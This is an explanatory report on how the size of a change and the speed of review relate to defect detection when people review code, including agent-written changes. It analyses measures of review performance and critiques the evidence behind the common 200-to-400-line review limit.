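# Change size, review speed and defect detection in code review of AI-generated changes

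## What a code review is and how its success is measured

In code review, programmers check source code that someone else wrote, usually before it joins the shared version of a program. The best-known purpose of review is to catch defects, meaning mistakes that make the program behave wrongly. Studies going back to the 1970s link missed defects to reviewing a lot of code at once and to reading it fast. Both matter more now that AI systems write code in bulk. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes code being submitted faster than the available people can review it.

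The reviewer's unit of work is the change, which is the set of edits that an author submits for review together. Programmers also call it a diff, a patch or a pull request, depending on the tool. A change can replace a single word or add a feature across dozens of files. The author decides how to divide the work into changes, so the size of a change is partly the author's choice.

### What the reviewer sees and what approval does

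A reviewer mostly looks at a comparison of old and new text. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, the reviewer can view the old and new lines side by side or in one column. Added lines appear in green with a plus sign, removed lines appear in red with a minus sign, and the files are in alphabetical order, according to GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests*. This order doesn't show which files explain others, so the reviewer has to work that out.

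*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment that includes a small change to a text editor. The change lets the user rearrange the columns in a file browser. It switches a setting from "false" to "true", adds a function that moves a column's data from one position to another, and adds a call to that function. The reviewer sees the old and new code side by side. The new side has 31 lines, including at most four lines of surrounding code above and below each edit. Two of the change's three defects are wrong boundary checks inside the new function, which a reviewer can find by reading that function closely. The third is called a delocalized defect because it shows up only when the reviewer compares the call with the function.

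After reading the change, the reviewer comments on particular lines and gives a verdict. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three: comment, approve, or request changes. Approval signals that the change is ready to merge (become part of the main version). A project can require approvals before anyone merges, but owners and administrators can still merge without them, as GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a project can also choose to have new edits to the code cancel an earlier approval. An approval records that somebody accepted the change, but not how much of it that person read.

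Code review used to be much more laborious. In 1976, Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* set out the procedure that IBM's programmers called inspection. It took a team of about four, made up of a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. After an overview and individual preparation, they met, and one of them paraphrased every piece of logic aloud while the group noted errors without discussing solutions. Rework and a follow-up check came next. Fagan limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that, and he estimated that the whole process took 90 to 100 person-hours for systems software. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* describes the practice that has largely replaced inspection as informal, tool-based and regular. According to *Rethinking Code Review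 in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), part of the case for dropping the meeting came from Lawrence Votta, who found that most defects surfaced during individual preparation. Fagan had believed that most surfaced in the meeting. An inspection team worked through a design or a module on a schedule, whereas today's reviewer usually reads a change alone and decides how long to spend on it.

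### How a coding agent's work arrives

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming tasks with little or no supervision. It searches the code, plans, edits files and runs tests. GitHub's agent, Copilot, starts from a written task, often an "issue" describing a bug or a requested feature. It works in a temporary environment for at most 59 minutes and can open only one pull request per task, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on the size of the task it is given.

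When the agent finishes, it requests a review from the person who gave it the task. That person can approve the pull request, but if the project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count theirs, and someone else has to approve as well. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows a typical exchange in which Copilot submitted a patch with a detailed description, a human reviewer commented, and Copilot revised the code and replied. The paper's dataset contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents, with a cutoff of August 1, 2025. Plenty of other agent-written code reaches reviewers under a human's name, and they see the same kind of diff. In this report, an agent-written change is any change whose code came mostly from an agent, whoever submits it.

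### Defects are one purpose among several

When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 developers and testers at Microsoft, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, more than any other reason. Respondents also valued tidier code, better solutions, sharing knowledge across the team, and having more than one person understand each part of the program. But of the 570 review comments the researchers classified, 14% concerned defects and 29% concerned improvements such as readability, so the number of comments is a poor measure of the number of defects.

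In a survey by Newman and colleagues at a large software company in the summer of 2026, 71% of the developers who answered the question said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Review also spreads accountability. The textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* treats a reviewer who approves a change as equally responsible for it. People disagree over whether review still needs a human. Newman and colleagues cite the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code, and guidelines from Debian and the security organisation OWASP that require human review of every pull request.

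An oversized change could plausibly harm any of these purposes, but the older findings on size and speed are mostly about defects, and the rest of this report focuses on them.

### Four measures

Suppose a change has L lines and contains D defects. A reviewer spends T hours on it and finds F of the defects.

- Review rate = L ÷ T, in lines per hour.
- Review effectiveness = F ÷ D, the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds.
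- Review efficiency = F ÷ T, in defects found per hour.
- Defect density found = 1,000 × F ÷ L, in defects found per thousand lines reviewed.

A review can have high efficiency but low effectiveness. A reviewer who spots two obvious mistakes in five minutes and then approves the change has an efficiency of 24 defects an hour. If the change contained ten defects, effectiveness was 20%. Effectiveness matters most to someone who wants to know what share of defects reaches the program, and it is the only one of the four measures that requires D.

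Two identities follow from the definitions:

- Defect density found = effectiveness × density of defects present, where the density present is 1,000 × D ÷ L.
- Defect density found = 1,000 × efficiency ÷ review rate.

The density of defects found in a review depends on the code as well as on the reviewer. It must fall when reviewers read faster, unless they also find more defects per hour.

Studies use these terms inconsistently, which makes their results harder to compare. Fagan's "error detection efficiency" is effectiveness as defined above, the number of errors an inspection finds divided by all errors in the product beforehand. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, a field study by Peter Rigby and colleagues, measures effectiveness by the number of issues discussed during review. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* defines the "defect density" behind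 the Cisco study's well-known limit on change size as the density of defects found in review.

### Why field studies rarely report effectiveness

In ordinary work nobody knows D, the total number of defects in a change. A field study can usually only estimate it by adding the defects found later to those found in review. Fagan did this for a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found 8 more, and the first six months of use revealed none. The inspections therefore found 82% of the known errors. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, so the true share was at most 82% and possibly much lower.

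Without such follow-up, researchers in the field use density found or plain counts. Density found can be used to judge either the code or the reviewers, but each use requires a different assumption. Fagan used it to judge code. In one of Fagan's example tables, inspections found 4 errors in the 128 lines of a module called Echo, or 31 per thousand, and 3 in the 195 lines of a module called Delta, or 15 per thousand. Fagan suggested that managers might reinspect Echo or even rewrite it, and noted that the ranking holds if effectiveness was fairly constant across inspections. Using density found to judge reviewers requires assuming instead that the density of defects present was constant.

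That second assumption is shaky. AgileConnection tells readers to expect at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code, a gap that has nothing to do with the size of a change. The three changes that Baum and colleagues used make the problem concrete. They showed reviewers 31, 233 and 490 lines, and contained 3, 10 and 9 known defects. A reviewer who found exactly half the defects in each would record densities of about 48, 21 and 9 per thousand lines. On a chart that looks like a collapse, yet effectiveness is 50% throughout. (The researchers planted most of these defects, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and say nothing about how defects are spread in natural code.)

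Counts of defects found tend to mislead in the other direction, because they can rise even as review gets worse. Rigby and colleagues found that reviewers caught more defects in larger open-source changes. Baum and colleagues suspect that this is because larger changes contain more defects, even though reviewers find a smaller share of them.

Experiments get around the missing D by planting defects. Baum and colleagues took real changes from an open-source text editor and added realistic mistakes until each change had a known total, against which they could score every reviewer. But the participants were reading code they probably didn't know, could not open the rest of the program, and were told to look only for correctness errors. The percentage of defects found also depends on which defects the researchers plant. Theirs ranged from misspelled messages to a possible stall in concurrent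 code, and including more concurrency defects would have lowered everyone's score. Effectiveness figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons within one experiment are much safer, particularly when the same kind of defect appears in both conditions.

### A reviewer who finds six defects an hour

The density of defects found can mislead even when the code is uniform. Suppose every change contains 50 defects per thousand lines. A reviewer spends exactly one hour on each change, whatever its size, and always finds six defects.

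| Lines in the change | Defects present | Defects found | Review rate (lines per hour) | Density found (per 1,000 lines) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 6 | 200 | 30 | 60% |
| 400 | 20 | 6 | 400 | 15 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6 | 1,000 | 6 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 6 | 2,000 | 3 | 6% |

A plot of the density of defects found against change size would drop steeply at first and then flatten, even though the reviewer performs identically every time. The curve is 6,000 divided by the number of lines, and it would have this shape for any reviewer whose number of finds per review doesn't depend on size. It is therefore not evidence that the reviewer's attention declines sharply at around 400 lines.

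Effectiveness does fall, however. The 2,000-line change goes into the program with 94 defects still in it, so a team with these habits is right to worry about large changes. But the table can't show that size caused the fall, because size and review rate rise together in every row. If the reviewer spent five hours on the 1,000-line change and still found six defects an hour, they would find 30. Effectiveness would return to 60% and density found to 30, the same as for the 200-line change.

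The same arithmetic applies if the author splits the 1,000-line change into five changes of 200 lines. If the reviewer spends an hour on each, the reviewer again finds 30 defects in total. If the reviewer spends twelve minutes on each, the total is six, the same as before the split. In this invented example, smaller changes help only if they lead reviewers to spend more time in total.

Size itself has an effect if reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in a larger change while reading at the same rate. Suppose the reviewer reads the 1,000-line change at the original 200 lines an hour, takes five hours, and finds only 20 of the 50 defects. Effectiveness has dropped from 60% to 40%, and review rate can't explain the drop because it hasn't changed. The cause may be tiredness or the difficulty of keeping distant parts of the code in mind. To distinguish this case from the one in the table,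 researchers have to record reading time along with size, or place the same kind of defect in a small change and a large one and compare how often reviewers catch it.

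## How fast reviewers read and how many defects they find

The advice to read code slowly began as a way to schedule meetings. Fagan listed a speed for each stage of an inspection so that managers could set aside enough time. Inspectors would prepare individually at 125 lines of code an hour, then go through the code together at 150. These figures did not come from comparing fast inspections with slow ones. Fagan called them conservative, limited them to systems programming (operating systems and similar software), and expected projects to replace them as they built up their own records.

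Fagan's own paper also reports much faster inspections at Aetna, where the inspectors prepared at 709 statements an hour and covered 539 an hour in the meeting. Fagan put the Aetna rates, for design and code, at four to six times those for systems programming. The Aetna inspections found 82% of the known errors, while inspections in one systems project found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. These results are little evidence that speed helps, because an insurer's COBOL program is probably easier to read than an operating system, and the Aetna figure also covers six months of use. They do suggest that no single rate suits all code. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each installation to adapt the time estimates to its own circumstances.

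Fagan's rates are also slower than they look because each inspector went through the code twice. For 1,000 lines, each inspector spent eight hours preparing and nearly seven hours in meetings, which is about 68 lines an hour. That is roughly a third of the speed of a reviewer who reads a change once at 200 lines an hour.

Later guidelines drew on more data. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred code inspections and the results of later testing. Its model related the hours spent per thousand lines to how effective the inspection was, and was used to set recommended preparation times and inspection rates. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports that developers of telephone-switching software at Lucent in the mid-1990s generally kept to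 300 lines in at most two hours. That is 150 lines an hour, the same as Fagan's meeting rate. The main support for the figure of 200 lines an hour, which researchers later applied to modern code review, is a study of people reviewing their own programs.

### Developers reviewing their own programs

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) uses data from the Personal Software Process, a method that developers learn by writing a series of programs while logging their time and defects. They review their own design and then their code before testing. Because the log also includes defects found later, it can be used to estimate how effective the reviews were.

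Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of data, with 371 and 246 programs. They used regression and mixed models, which can account for the tendency of programs by the same developer to resemble each other. Review rate was a significant factor in effectiveness even after they accounted for developer ability and other process features that mattered. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

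Those percentages describe the slower reviews. The evidence that reviewers tend to miss more defects when they read faster comes from the statistical models, and a significant effect of rate doesn't imply that detection drops suddenly at 200 lines an hour. Someone reading at 210 has no particular reason to worry. Staying under the limit doesn't make a review thorough either, since the slower reviewers still missed a substantial minority of the code defects.

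The control for ability matters because weaker developers might both read faster and miss more defects. Years of experience would have been a poor substitute for ability as a control. In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) found that program size, programmer ability and a disciplined process affected quality, while years of experience and choice of programming language did not. Paulk also noted that people can hold reviews consistently and still read faster than recommended.

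The bigger difficulty is applying the result to someone else's code. Developers in these courses already knew what their programs were supposed to do. A reviewer of a colleague's change has to work that out first, so 200 lines an hour might be too fast. On the other hand, an author can easily repeat the misunderstanding that caused a defect, and reading slowly may not fix that. The share of defects found also varies between analyses of course data. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design. It seems reasonable to conclude from Kemerer and Paulk that rate matters when one person reads code, and to treat 200 lines an hour as a rough guide outside the setting they studied.

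### Slower reading usually means more time

A reviewer can lower their review rate by spending longer on the same code or by reviewing less code in the same time. For a change of a given size, a slower review always takes longer, so if the slower reviewer finds more defects, the cause could be the extra time.

The same point matters for the statistics. Suppose a researcher models effectiveness as

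effectiveness = a − b × log(review rate).

Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, this is equivalent to

effectiveness = a − b × log(lines) + b × log(hours).

Because rate is the model's only predictor, halving the code and doubling the time help equally in its predictions. That might be true in practice, but to test it, the researcher has to enter size and time separately.

Review rate also doesn't show how the reviewer used the time. Two quick passes can give the same rate as one slow pass, or as studying the difficult 100 lines of a change closely and skimming the other 300. A speed limit therefore mostly enforces a minimum review time, and doesn't ensure that reviewers use that time well.

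### Separating preparation time from size

*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) did enter the two separately. It used records from 340 reviews at a Lucent centre in Nuremberg that developed optical networking products. The records for each review included the total hours reviewers spent preparing, the size of the material (pages for documents, lines for code) and the number of defects found.

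The study used path analysis to estimate a chain of relationships in which larger material may lead people to prepare for longer, and both size and preparation may affect the number of defects found. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, with all quantities on a logarithmic scale. For example, among code reviews of equal size, one standard deviation more preparation went with 0.56 standard deviations more defects found.

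| Material | Reviews | Effect of size on preparation | Effect of preparation on defects found | Direct effect of size on defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 145 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Designs | 94 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Code | 101 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) |

Preparation time had a stronger direct relationship than size with the number of defects found in specifications, designs and code. Size also had an indirect effect, because people prepared somewhat longer for larger material. The direct and indirect effects of size add up to 0.24 for specifications, 0.52 for designs and 0.29 for code. The effect of size came close to that of preparation time only for designs.

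Size accounted for only about 8% of the variation in preparation effort for code (the square of the 0.29 correlation), which may be the most useful result here. Reviewers apparently spent less time per line on larger pieces of code, so review rate rose with size.

These reviewers were also reading much faster than the guidelines recommend. The median piece of code had 1,450 lines, most reviews had three reviewers, and the whole team usually spent a total of two to eight hours preparing. Even at eight hours, three reviewers sharing the time equally would each have read about 540 lines an hour. This rough calculation from typical values suggests that the study is better evidence on whether extra time helps hurried reviewers than on whether 150 lines an hour is better than 200.

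At a given level of preparation, reviewers found hardly any more defects in larger pieces of code. If larger pieces contained proportionally more defects, reviewers must have found a smaller share of them, like the hypothetical reviewer in the previous section who always finds six an hour. However, Laitenberger and colleagues cite work by Les Hatton suggesting that larger pieces of software contain fewer defects per line. Their own data cover only the defects found, so they can't show whether this was true of the code reviewed.

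More preparation brought diminishing returns. The researchers fitted curves of the form

defects found = α × (preparation effort)^β, with β between 0 and 1.

If β were 0.5, for instance, doubling the effort would raise the number of defects found by about 41%. The number may rise more slowly than effort because reviewers get tired, face deadlines, or find the easier defects first. A curve of this form keeps rising slowly without reaching a ceiling, although Laitenberger and colleagues describe the pattern as a ceiling effect.

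The preparation result calls for caution for two reasons. First, a team's total hours can rise because each person reads for longer or because more people take part. The relationship remained significant when the researchers used hours per reviewer instead (0.52 for code), but they still couldn't tell whether extra reviewers or longer preparation was responsible. Second, the direction of cause and effect is an assumption. Finding defects could also lengthen preparation, because it gives reviewers a reason to keep reading and they need time to write the defects down.

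### More reviewers, more hours, no more defects

The Lucent experiment by Porter and colleagues is useful evidence on the effect of extra reviewers because the researchers assigned team sizes at random. Over 18 months, professional developers building a compiler carried out 88 code inspections. Each inspection used one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. In some of the two-team inspections, the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. The researchers also chose the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11.

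Teams of four spent significantly more hours per thousand lines than teams of two, but did not find more defects. Single reviewers did worse than either. Replacing one team of four with two teams of two, or one pair with two individuals working separately, did not change the number of defects found. Having the author make repairs between sessions had no clear benefit and sometimes caused long delays.

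This result conflicts with any simple theory in which more hours of human attention lead to more defects found. Porter and colleagues point to the meetings, where larger teams made no more new discoveries and threw out a larger share of the issues that people had raised beforehand, possibly including real defects. Duplicated effort doesn't explain the result, because reviewers rarely found the same defect during preparation. If the meetings are the cause, the result has limited relevance to a modern reviewer who comments directly on a change without a meeting.

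The experiment was also too small to rule out modest benefits from bigger teams. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, 26 used a single pair, and 7 used one person. The researchers measured defects found per thousand lines and relied on random assignment to even out differences in the code. They did not vary reading speed. The experiment does show that adding hours by bringing in more people is a poor substitute for adding hours by having the same person read more carefully.

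### How much depends on the reviewer and the code

The number of defects found varied widely even among inspections with the same team arrangement. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) reanalyzed the 88 inspections to find out why. Their main model explained about half of the variation using the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two particular reviewers was present.

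In the table of results, the sum of squares, which measures how much variation a factor accounts for, was about 60 for code size, 44 for the part of the compiler, and 33 and 35 for the two reviewers. It was less than 3 for team size, about 1 for the number of sessions, and 4 for repairs between sessions. None of these three factors was statistically significant.

Which reviewers took part therefore made a large difference. The researchers identified the two reviewers as factors through a stepwise search of many possible factors, which can pick out accidental patterns, but both also appeared in the separate models for preparation and for meetings. This makes Kemerer and Paulk's control for ability look even more important. If a company's best reviewers read slowly, or if managers give them the hardest code, a comparison of fast and slow reviews will partly reflect differences between the reviewers.

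The effects of the code itself are harder to interpret because different authors wrote different parts of the compiler, and the team built some parts earlier than others. For example, the author whose code had the fewest reported defects wrote almost all of the symbol table. The model doesn't show whether that code was easy to write, the author was careful, or the team had learned from earlier mistakes.

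Size was the strongest single factor in Porter and colleagues' model of the number of defects found. This need not contradict the Nuremberg results, because the number found can rise with size even when the share found does not. The model also left out preparation time, so its estimate for size includes any effect of reviewers spending longer on larger code.

They left preparation time out because they thought it was partly a result of finding defects. Across 233 individual reports, the correlation between preparation time and defects found was only 0.26, considerably weaker than the corresponding relationship in Nuremberg. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one concerns individuals and the other concerns whole teams after accounting for size. The company's guideline of 300 lines in two hours may have weakened the correlation by keeping people from reading at very different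 speeds. We can't infer from a low correlation among fairly careful readers what would happen if they read five times as fast.

### Hasty approvals and later defects

Today's review tools record when an author uploads a change and when someone approves it, but usually not how long anyone spent reading. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, used these times to look for a link between hurried reviews and defects in released software. They called a change "hastily reviewed" if someone approved it too soon to have read it at 200 lines an hour. For a 400-line change, that meant approval less than two hours after upload.

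The researchers applied this definition to three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications; VTK, a graphics toolkit; and ITK, a toolkit for analysing images. For each component (a directory of code), they calculated the share of changes with hasty reviews and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. Their models accounted for other factors associated with defects, including the component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it. They kept only components in which every change had been reviewed, which left eight from VTK, too few to analyse.

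Hasty reviews were significantly associated with later defects in Qt 5.1.0, but not in Qt 5.0.0 or ITK 4.3.0. The ITK analysis covered only 125 components, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Small sample size is a less convincing explanation for Qt 5.0.0, which had 1,201 components, slightly more than Qt 5.1.0. Approving changes without discussion was associated with more defects in all three releases.

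For Qt 5.1.0, McIntosh and colleagues report that their model predicts a post-release defect in a typical component once about a tenth of its changes have had hasty reviews. This overstates the effect because they rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 0.1 defects would appear as one.

The measure of haste misses a lot of hurried reviewing. A 400-line change that sits untouched overnight and is then approved after a 30-second glance doesn't count as hasty. The researchers argue, fairly, that the changes they did flag must have been rushed, but the missed cases would tend to make any difference between careful and careless reviewing harder to detect. The mixed results are therefore weak evidence against an effect of speed.

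Large changes are also more likely to be labelled "hasty", even if reviewers approve every change after the same delay, because a 10-line change avoids the label after three minutes and a 2,000-line change only after ten hours. The models controlled for component size but not for the size of individual changes, so the positive result in Qt 5.1.0 could partly reflect large changes being risky for other reasons. Moving the threshold from 200 to 100 lines an hour made little difference to the models, which is some further reason to doubt that 200 marks a natural boundary between careful and careless reading.

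## Where the 200-to-400-line limit comes from

Programmers often hear that they shouldn't review more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. The source usually cited for this limit is a 2006 SmartBear study of developers at Cisco. SmartBear sells the code review tool that the developers used.

### What the study did and found

For ten months, 50 developers of MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing product, reviewed every change before adding it to the shared code. AgileConnection reports a total of 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Their review tool recorded the number of lines, person-hours and defects for each review. The rules prohibited meetings, according to Smart Bear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*.

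The full account is a chapter of *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book by SmartBear's founder Jason Cohen and colleagues. Mike Conley (2009) quotes and summarises the chapter in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. The researchers did not fully trust the tool's defect log, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, which covers much more than mistakes that make a program misbehave. Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that reviewers commonly find a problem in a comment (a note in the code for human readers) or ask for a better one.

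Reviewers in the sample found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. In 61% of the reviews they found none, and in the others the density ranged fairly evenly from 10 to 130. Density was often several times the average in changes of under 200 lines and dropped off in larger ones. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

The researchers also compared defect density with review speed. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found an above-average density of defects. Above 450 lines an hour, density was below average in 87% of cases. The researchers also advised reviewers to stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most.

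Reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and in 94% of reviews they found fewer than 20 an hour, whatever the size of the change.

### Reading density as effectiveness

The case for the size limit in AgileConnection starts with two reviewers reading the same code, where the one who finds more defects is more effective. To compare reviews of different code, SmartBear divides the number of defects found by the number of lines. The first comparison is sound, but the second assumes that small and large changes at Cisco had the same number of defects per line.

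Cohen's interview gives a reason to doubt that the small and large changes at Cisco were alike. Cohen says that managers give risky code to their best people, and that reviewers then point out every little thing. If the risky fixes tended to be small, while large changes included a lot of routine code, defect density would have fallen with size even if reviewers were equally good at finding defects in both.

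SmartBear interpreted low density differently in another part of the study. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and density never exceeded 30 defects per thousand lines. SmartBear took this to mean that the authors had already removed most of their defects while writing the notes. For large changes, it took low density to mean that reviewers were missing more. Either interpretation could be right, but which one is right can't be determined from density alone. SmartBear checked the first interpretation by reading 300 annotated reviews for signs that the reviewers were still thinking for themselves. Conley remained sceptical and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines. Neither Conley nor AgileConnection describes a similar check for large changes.

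### Very few large changes on the chart

The blog post *A bogus study on code review* (2017) recovered 213 data points from the study's chart of density against size, and only two were above 400 lines. The white paper's statement that density is "almost zero after 400" therefore seems to rest on very little data.

This is surprising, because 3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines per review. A few very large changes could account for much of that average, and the researchers also removed some of the data before analysing it. But we can't learn much from the chart about changes of 1,000 lines or more.

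The same post points out that 147 of the 213 reviews had a density of zero, and that 138 of those covered changes of at most 100 lines. It treats a zero as a complete failure by the reviewer and concludes that reviewers handle small changes badly, contrary to SmartBear's claim. That conclusion is too strong, because even at the study's average of 32 defects per thousand lines, a reviewer would find an average of only 0.64 defects in a typical 20-line change. If the finds were scattered at random, the reviewer would find nothing in about 53% of such changes.

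Short changes also produce some very high defect densities, since one defect in a 10-line change is 100 per thousand lines, while one in a 200-line change is 5. The left side of the chart would therefore have high points even if reviewers were no better at small changes. A fairer comparison would pool all reviews in each size range, including those that found no defects, and divide total defects by total lines. This still wouldn't account for unknown defects.

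### How much of the decline could come from a constant finding rate?

Conley quotes the chapter as concluding that the "defect rate is constant across all the reviews regardless of external factors". The evidence supports only a rough ceiling, since 94% of reviews had rates below 20 defects an hour and the many reviews that found none had a rate of zero. But suppose reviewers did find 15 defects an hour. What would happen to defect density as changes got larger?

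The answer depends on how long they spent. The table shows the density found, per thousand lines, under three invented patterns of reviewing.

| Lines in the change | 30 minutes for every change | 500 lines an hour | 10 minutes, plus reading at 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 30 | 55 |
| 200 | 38 | 30 | 43 |
| 400 | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| 800 | 9 | 30 | 33 |

If reviewers spend half an hour on every change, whatever its size, finding defects at a constant hourly rate explains the whole decline in defect density, as it did for the hypothetical reviewer who found six defects in every one-hour review. If they read at a steady pace instead, the constant rate causes no decline. If they read at a steady pace but add a fixed ten minutes to each review, density falls at first and then levels off. Some fixed time per review is realistic, because *DeputyDev* (2025), a study of an AI assistant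 for reviewers, describes overheads such as context switching that make small pull requests take more time per line.

SmartBear's original explanation, in AgileConnection, was that reviewers don't want to spend weeks on a review, so they inevitably do a worse job on each file. The company's later web page, *Best Practices for Code Review*, instead says that the brain can process only so much information at once. If time is the problem, a reviewer can fix it by spending longer on a large change, but a mental limit might remain however long they spend.

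However, the Cisco results don't fully fit the time explanation. According to Conley, the researchers found no discernible correlation between the size of a change and how fast people read it. That resembles the steady pace in the table, where a constant finding rate causes no decline in density. Density is the finding rate divided by the pace, so a density that falls with size, a constant finding rate and a pace unrelated to size can't all be exactly right.

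The constant finding rate looks like the weakest of the three. SmartBear's own summary says reviewers can find more than 15 defects an hour in changes under about 150 lines. Reviewers could also have read large changes moderately faster without anyone noticing, because their speeds varied widely. Laitenberger and colleagues did find that reviewers at Lucent tended to read large changes faster. So a roughly constant finding rate might explain most of the decline or very little of it. Settling this would require the size, time and number of defects for each review.

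### The speed limit has a similar problem

At 15 defects an hour, a reviewer records a density above 32 per thousand lines whenever they read more slowly than

15 × 1,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 470 lines an hour.

A reviewer who always found 15 defects an hour would therefore look better than average below 470 lines an hour and worse than average above it. That figure is close to the study's boundary of 400 to 450. The match may be partly luck, since both averages come from reviews that varied widely, but a boundary in that range needn't mean that reviewers suddenly become careless.

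The figure of 87% is also less striking given that most reviews in the sample were below average. Of all the reviews, 61% found nothing, and if the other densities were spread evenly from 10 to 130, another 7% would have been below the average of 32. Fast reviews still did worse, but the 87% should be compared with roughly 68%, assuming that the sample resembles the reviews in the speed analysis.

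Reviewers who read quickly can still miss defects. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour will find half as many in a change if they spend half as long on it. Kemerer and Paulk's analysis gives a better reason to think that speed matters, because it used estimates of effectiveness and accounted for developer ability.

### Why stop after an hour?

AgileConnection derives the limit on session length from the other two limits. If nobody should review more than 400 lines, or read faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. The article adds that this agrees with other research on concentration, which it says supports the credibility of the whole study. But the calculation gives only the time a 400-line review takes at that speed. It doesn't show that reviewers get worse after an hour, and anyone who reads the same 400 lines more slowly, as the study recommends,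 will need more than an hour.

Conley says that the study noted a stark drop in effectiveness after about an hour, and the white paper says that reviewers wear out and stop finding defects. The textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* says that effectiveness falls to near zero, citing work from 2000 by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood. The Entropic Thoughts post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, citing the 2010 book *Making Software*, gives a rate of about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing each day, if the reviewer covers less than about 50 lines in that time. That is six defects an hour, well below Cisco's 15. Cisco's broad definition of a defect may explain some of the gap.

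Reviewers may find fewer defects as a session goes on because they are tired, or because they have already found all the defects they can. Someone who spends two hours on 200 lines may find little in the second hour for the latter reason, and might still do well on fresh code. A tired reviewer would do badly on fresh code too, and should take a break. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need to vary what people read in the second hour.

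A limit on session length doesn't limit the size of a change, because a reviewer can read 1,000 lines over several sittings. At Fagan's rates, that much code would take nearly seven hours of meetings, which his two-hour limit would spread over at least four sessions. However, the reviewer has to remember earlier parts of the code after each break, which may make the review harder.

### The claim that reviewers find 70 to 90% of defects

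SmartBear's white paper says that a review of 200 to 400 lines, spread over no more than 60 to 90 minutes, should find 70 to 90% of the defects. Its web page gives the same figure for a proper review. Because the figure is a share of all defects, it requires an estimate of how many were present.

The Cisco study had no such estimate. The white paper defines density as the number of defects found, "not how many there are". It gives no other data for the 70 to 90% figure, which does not appear in the study's conclusions as AgileConnection and Conley report them. The figure is not a result of the Cisco study, but may come from SmartBear's general experience or older work on inspections.

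It is also high compared with other estimates. Kemerer and Paulk's slower reviewers found a little more than half of the defects in their own code. An instructor's blog post, *peer review spreadsheet* (2013), reports that students' peer reviews found about 10% of defects before the class adopted a spreadsheet for recording reviews and about 50% afterwards. The instructor considers about 50% normal and doesn't claim academic rigour. Fagan's inspections at Aetna did find 82% of the known errors, but they were formal inspections.

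The size limit has also changed in retelling. Atlassian's *code review best practices* says that most bugs are found in the first 200 lines, and credits Cisco. But the study's chart compares changes of different sizes and doesn't record where in a change the reviewer found each defect, so it can't show that people read the first 200 lines well and the rest badly. *A bogus study on code review* also found a version of the chart in circulation whose density scale was wrong by a factor of four.

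### Other evidence on size

Studies of defects that escape review are more relevant because they provide evidence of what reviewers missed. In *Factors Affecting Design Inspection Effectiveness in Software Development* (1997), Raz and Yaung analysed such defects from design inspections for two maintenance releases of a large software product. They found that the size of the material affected how likely defects were to escape, which supports a size effect, although for designs rather than code. They also found that the less effective inspections were those that people spent the most time on. This doesn't show that extra time was harmful, because difficult designs could plausibly both take longer to inspect and have more defects that escape. But it does make it harder to accept that size matters only because it uses up the reviewer's time.

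In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby and colleagues used the archives of six large projects and found that larger changes yield more defects in total. This doesn't conflict with the Cisco chart, because the total can rise while the density falls. For example, if a 100-line change yields two defects and a 1,000-line change yields five, the density falls from 20 to 5 defects per thousand lines.

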